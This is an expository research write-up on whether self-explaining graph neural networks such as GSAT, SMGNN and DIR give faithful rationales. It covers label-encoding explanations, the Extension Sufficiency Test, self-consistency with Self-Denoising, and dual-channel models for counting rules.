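$$e(G) = z_{\varphi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

and states that this pair reaches the lowest possible expected loss in five self-explaining GNNs. These are GSAT, GMT-lin, CAL, LRI (a relative of GSAT with the same penalty) and SMGNN, which penalizes the average score of the nodes.

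The theorem requires that the graph determine the label without noise and that the data contain an anchor set. The extractor must also be "hard", meaning that it gives each node one of two scores, and it must select at least one node.

The penalties on large rationales explain the result. For RBGV, Azzolin and colleagues set GSAT's base rate to 0.3. Each node in the rationale then adds $\log(1/0.3)$, or about 1.20, to the penalty before weighting, and the other nodes add nothing. A rationale needs at least one node, so a single green node has the smallest possible penalty. In a graph with 45 red and 35 blue nodes, a rationale containing all 80 would have 80 times the penalty and would not improve the prediction. SMGNN's loss has the same effect, because it adds $\frac{\lambda}{|V|}\sum_u p_u$, where $p_u$ is the score of node $u$, $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $\lambda$ is a weight.

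CAL has no such penalty, so the theorem means less for it. The code minimises CAL's loss, but a good explanation can also minimise it.

A second theorem replaces the anchor nodes with subgraphs, which need not occur in every graph. It only requires that the subgraphs can be divided into one group per label, so that every graph contains at least one subgraph from its own label's group. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, encoding the label in them incurs no greater penalty than giving the true explanation. Real data could easily meet this condition. For example, most molecules in MUTAG contain both carbon and hydrogen, and neither atom is very informative about mutagenicity.

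The extractor must also be able to compute the label and encode it in an anchor node's score. In an ordinary GNN, an isolated node receives no messages, so its score could not depend on the colours of other nodes. Azzolin and colleagues used a GNN that adds a summary of the whole graph to every node in every layer, so the green and violet nodes receive the colour counts. Without this summary, the encoding in RBGV would be much harder to learn, though anchor nodes with edges could still receive the evidence from their neighbours.

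This shows only that the code is among the best solutions, not that training finds it. To check whether it does, we need a test that can detect such explanations.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Take a negative graph with three red and two blue nodes, for which the coding model shows the green node. Four tests of sufficiency give these results:

| Test | Change outside the rationale | Outcome |
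|---|---|---|
| Fid− | delete everything | no red or blue nodes: still negative |
| RFid− | delete random edges | same colours: still negative |
| Suf | insert the remainder of another negative graph | still no more blue than red: negative |
| EST | delete any selection of nodes and edges | for example, one red and two blue: positive |

Only the last test reveals that the green node was not the reason. Azzolin and colleagues call it the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) and define it as

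$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

$R$ is the rationale, $G'$ is any part of the graph that includes the rationale, and $d$ measures how much the prediction changes. The whole model runs again on each $G'$, so the extractor selects a rationale again each time. EST takes the largest change instead of the average because averaging over many harmless deletions could hide one that matters.

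Tests of necessity cannot detect such explanations. Removing the green node changes the prediction because the classifier has learned to depend on the code. The node is therefore necessary for the classifier, but it does not show how the model reached its answer.

Nobody can try every subgraph, so Azzolin and colleagues draw 50 at random for each explanation, keeping each outside node with probability 0.5 and then each remaining outside edge with the same probability. A test rejects the explanation if any of its altered graphs changes the predicted label or leaves the model close to undecided. How often this succeeds on RBGV depends on how close the two counts are:

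| Red and blue nodes | Random subgraphs with more blue than red |
|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 19% |
| 45 and 35 | about 11% |
| 60 and 20 | about 1 in 730,000 |

For the first two graphs, 50 draws almost certainly include a subgraph that changes the answer. For the third, they almost certainly don't, so EST accepts the green node, although the node explains that graph no better than the others.

Someone who controls the training can also deliberately produce explanations that encode the label. Azzolin and colleagues used a collection of these to compare the tests. The table gives the percentage that each test rejected (ideally 100%), as a range over DIR, GSAT and SMGNN.

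| Dataset | Fid− | RFid− | Suf | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Digits | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

EST is the only one of the four that does reasonably well on every dataset. Its rates on RBGV are about 50%, as we would expect if it catches the close counts and misses the lopsided ones. With more draws, its rate for GSAT on RBGV rose to about 65%.

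Suf looks equally good on the digits and slightly better on MUTAG, but it rejects explanations it should accept. Azzolin and colleagues tested this on RBGV and the digits with explanations that contained all the information needed. For RBGV, these were all the red nodes of a negative graph or all the blue nodes of a positive one. Suf rejected between 35% and 93% of them, depending on the model and dataset, while EST rejected at most 7%. In RBGV, this happens because Suf can combine three red nodes with the 20 blue nodes of another negative graph, which produces a graph that really is positive. EST only deletes, so it cannot create such a graph.

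### What normal training produced

Azzolin and colleagues then trained DIR, GSAT and SMGNN with their normal objectives. Besides RBGV and MUTAG, they used graphs made from images of handwritten digits, with patches of pixels as nodes, and a version of Graph-SST2 in which every sentence has exactly one comma and one full stop. The table gives accuracy and rejection rates in percent, averaged over several runs, while the descriptions of the explanations come from individual runs.

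| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | What the explanations showed | EST | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | the violet node (negative), one blue node (positive) | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | one red node (negative), one blue node (positive) | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | green and violet nodes (negative), nothing (positive) | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
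| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | the digit and some background | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | background | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | individual atoms | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | individual atoms | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5 | comma and full stop (negative), often words such as "and" (positive) | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | the whole sentence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
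| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | emotional words | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

The theorem does not cover DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes instead of penalizing large rationales. On RBGV, Azzolin and colleagues reduced that share from 50% to 1%, which leaves one or two nodes per graph, and DIR's accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 98.0%. Nobody can tell from one or two nodes whether a graph of 80 has more blue or more red, so the extractor must have done the comparison.

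In one run of SMGNN, the code was even simpler. The extractor highlighted the green and violet nodes in negative graphs and gave every node in positive graphs a score of zero. An empty rationale violates one of the theorem's conditions, but it still encodes a label. In this run, EST rejected 99% of the explanations for negative graphs. Fid− rejected none, because deleting everything outside the explanation leaves a graph without red or blue nodes, which is negative by definition.

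GSAT's explanations for RBGV look more sensible, since red nodes do count towards a negative label, but a single red node does not explain why a graph with 35 blue nodes is negative. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* calls such a rationale a *trivial explanation*, meaning a smallest subgraph that has the same label as the whole graph. A single red node qualifies because a graph with one red node and no blue ones is negative. The paper proves that losses like GSAT's are lowest for trivial explanations if the classifier applies the true rule to whatever subgraph it receives. Under that assumption, the violet node could not be the rationale for a positive graph, because a graph with no red or blue nodes is negative. The 2026 theorem drops the assumption and allows the classifier to learn which label each rationale stands for, so the violet node can be a rationale for positive graphs.

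Trivial explanations can mislead in other ways. Suppose the rule is that every node must have at least one neighbour, and a graph has two connected nodes and one isolated node. A reader would expect the explanation to show the isolated node, but any of the three nodes is a trivial explanation, because each has no neighbours when taken by itself and so breaks the rule.

These failures are not inevitable. SMGNN highlighted the background of digits, but on sentences it selected words such as "tragic" and "superficial", and EST rejected few of its explanations. GSAT found the digits, scoring 82.5 for ranking the digit's nodes above the background, compared with 43.2 for SMGNN and 50 for a random ranking. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that training can avoid the code but that users cannot control whether it does.

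The experiments may also make the failure look more common than it is in practice. Azzolin and colleagues tuned the models towards small explanations and gave every graph in RBGV and every sentence an anchor set. Keeping so few nodes reduced DIR's accuracy on MUTAG from 76.1% to 53.5%. Its accuracy on the digits was only 20.0%, but DIR does badly there even when it keeps more nodes. Azzolin and colleagues therefore did not test DIR's explanations on either dataset. They also acknowledge that it is hard to judge by eye whether the other two models' explanations on MUTAG are faithful.

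EST's high rejection rates on MUTAG do not prove that the rejected explanations are unfaithful. A GNN may change its prediction just because the input is unfamiliar, as McCloskey and colleagues warned about altered molecules, so EST can reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation.

### When the rationale contains too much

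EST also fails to reject explanations that include the whole input, which pass any sufficiency test but do not help the reader. On sentences, for example, GSAT gave every word a score close to 1, so the rationale was the whole sentence and there was nothing outside it to delete.

Label encoding is an extreme case of redundancy, in which a rationale contains elements that the prediction does not need. It tends to appear when the pressure towards small rationales is strong, while other forms of redundancy tend to appear when that pressure is weak. Tai and colleagues say redundancy is also why explanations can change with the random seed. If irrelevant edges carry only a small penalty, each training run can keep a different selection of them.

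A single trained model can also disagree with itself when we run it on its own explanation, a graph whose edges are weighted by the extractor's first scores $M^{(1)}$:

$$M^{(1)} = e(G), \qquad M^{(2)} = e(G \odot M^{(1)})$$

The explanation is self-inconsistent if the two sets of scores differ. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that faithfulness is closely tied to self-consistency, so we can train a model for faithfulness directly. They reason that a model given a rationale with all the evidence it needs should produce the same rationale again. On four datasets with known explanations, they found that the instability in GSAT and SMGNN came mainly from the features labeled as unimportant.

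An explanation can be self-consistent without being faithful, as in the coding model in RBGV. If we give the extractor only the green node, it finds no more blue nodes than red, so it selects the green node again. The explanation for a negative graph therefore passes the self-consistency check even though it is unfaithful. The violet node fails the check because the extractor either replaces it with the green one or has nothing to select.

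Strengthening the size penalty to curb redundancy can reduce accuracy. In their May 2026 paper on the causes of self-inconsistency, Tai and colleagues trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with increasing penalty weights. Accuracy stayed between about 95% and 97% at the lower weights, but fell to about 93% at a weight of 0.5 and 81% at a weight of 1.

They explain this with a hypothesis about three kinds of edges. Some score high because the model has learned a stable signal that they matter, and others score low because it has learned that they don't. The scores of the rest depend on the messages around them. A stronger penalty leaves a smaller total score to divide among the edges. At first the irrelevant edges lose their high scores, but if the penalty is too strong, the important edges lose their stable signal too.

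To test the hypothesis, Tai and colleagues measured how much each edge's score changed on the second pass and correlated this with the average change among neighbouring edges. With weak penalties, the correlation was higher for irrelevant edges than for motif edges. At the strongest penalty, it was sometimes higher for motif edges. This is consistent with the hypothesis but does not establish it, because neighbouring edges share a node, and a change in that node's vector would move both scores together, whatever signal the model had learned.

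Tai and colleagues say that too strong a penalty is incompatible with accurate prediction. That seems to be what happened on BA-2Motifs, but RBGV shows that a model can satisfy a strong penalty and still predict accurately by encoding the label. High accuracy under a strong penalty therefore doesn't prove that the small rationale contains the evidence.

Their remedy for redundancy, Self-Denoising, leaves the trained model unchanged and lowers the scores of unstable edges:

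$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\; m^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's scores on the two passes, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a motif edge scores 0.8 both times, while an irrelevant edge scores 0.9 and then 0.5. The irrelevant edge ranks higher at first. With $\eta = 1$, its score falls to 0.54 and the motif edge stays at 0.8, so the motif edge correctly ranks higher. Any $\eta$ above about 0.28 would also correct the order.

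Self-Denoising adds only 4–6% to the computation, but it relies on irrelevant edges having unstable scores. An irrelevant edge whose score never changes stays in the explanation, as would the green node in RBGV. If we feed the corrected scores back to the classifier, too strong a correction can also change the prediction.

### A separate channel for counting

One proposed remedy for label encoding, taken from work on text, adds a second predictor that tries to infer the label from everything outside the rationale, and trains the extractor to make this impossible. In RBGV, the extractor could no longer show only the green node, since the red and blue nodes outside the rationale would reveal the label. Azzolin and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because DIR has a similar component and still encoded the label. But DIR is a weak test of the idea, because the loss of its shortcut classifier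 does not train the extractor, so nothing forces the extractor to include the evidence in the rationale. Azzolin and colleagues also point out that the remedy encourages larger rationales with redundant and spurious parts.

A more basic difficulty is that no small subgraph can explain a count. In a negative graph with 45 red and 35 blue nodes, a rationale needs 35 of the red nodes, enough to match all the blue ones, to guarantee the label whichever other nodes we keep. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* calls a rationale with this guarantee and no unnecessary parts a *prime implicant*. EST would accept this rationale even if it tested every subgraph. But a reader shown 35 red nodes might never guess that the model was comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes.

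Motifs do not have this problem, because adding nodes and edges to a rationale that contains a house cannot remove the house. When a task depends only on whether a motif is present, every trivial explanation of a positive graph is also a prime implicant. A size penalty therefore pushes the extractor towards the right explanations in these tasks, although the extractor can still miss them by choosing a subgraph that encodes the label instead.

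The dual-channel GNN from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* handles motifs and counts separately, with a self-explaining GNN, $g_1$, and a linear classifier that ignores the edges, $g_2$:

$$g(G) = \mathrm{aggr}\big(g_1(G),\, g_2(G)\big), \qquad g_2(G) = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{u} x_u\Big)$$

The vector $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$, $W$ holds learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A small network, aggr, learns how much to use each channel. If the features record only whether a node is red or blue, their sum is the number of nodes of each colour. With a weight of −1 for red and +1 for blue, the second channel gives a value above 0.5 exactly when there are more blue nodes than red. These weights fully specify the rule, so the explanation needs no subgraph.

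The paper tests this on RedBlueNodes, which has the same counting task as RBGV. The dual-channel model used only the second channel and reached 100% accuracy. Switching off the self-explaining GNN left accuracy at 99% or 100%, while switching off the second channel reduced it to 50%. On TopoFeature, where a positive graph needs both a cycle and at least two red nodes, the model used both channels, and switching off either one reduced accuracy to 50–60%.

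The next table shows accuracy (%) under two distribution shifts per dataset, before and after adding the second channel. For RedBlueNodes and TopoFeature, the shifts are to larger graphs and to a different kind of base graph.

| Dataset | GSAT, first shift | GSAT, second shift | SMGNN, first shift | SMGNN, second shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | 98 → 100 | 98 → 100 | 97 → 99 | 85 → 100 |
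| TopoFeature | 81 → 87 | 87 → 86 | 55 → 93 | 75 → 98 |
| GOOD-Motif | 67 → 72 | 57 → 49 | 65 → 82 | 62 → 43 |

SMGNN improves accuracy a lot on TopoFeature, where a separate rule handles the red nodes and leaves the GNN to detect the cycle. On GOOD-Motif, where the label depends only on a motif, the second channel adds no useful information, and accuracy rises under one shift and falls under the other. The paper attributes this mixed result to the instability of models not trained to handle shifts.

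The differences are small on real data. With GSAT, the dual-channel model relied on the second channel for Graph-SST2, and accuracy rose from 86% to 87%. For MUTAG, it relied on the GNN, and accuracy stayed at 79%.

The second channel is a partial remedy because it can express only rules about sums of node features. For every other task, the model still depends on a self-explaining GNN whose extractor could encode the label. Azzolin and colleagues' 2026 experiments did not include dual-channel models, so they do not show how often the extractor encodes the label when a second channel is available.
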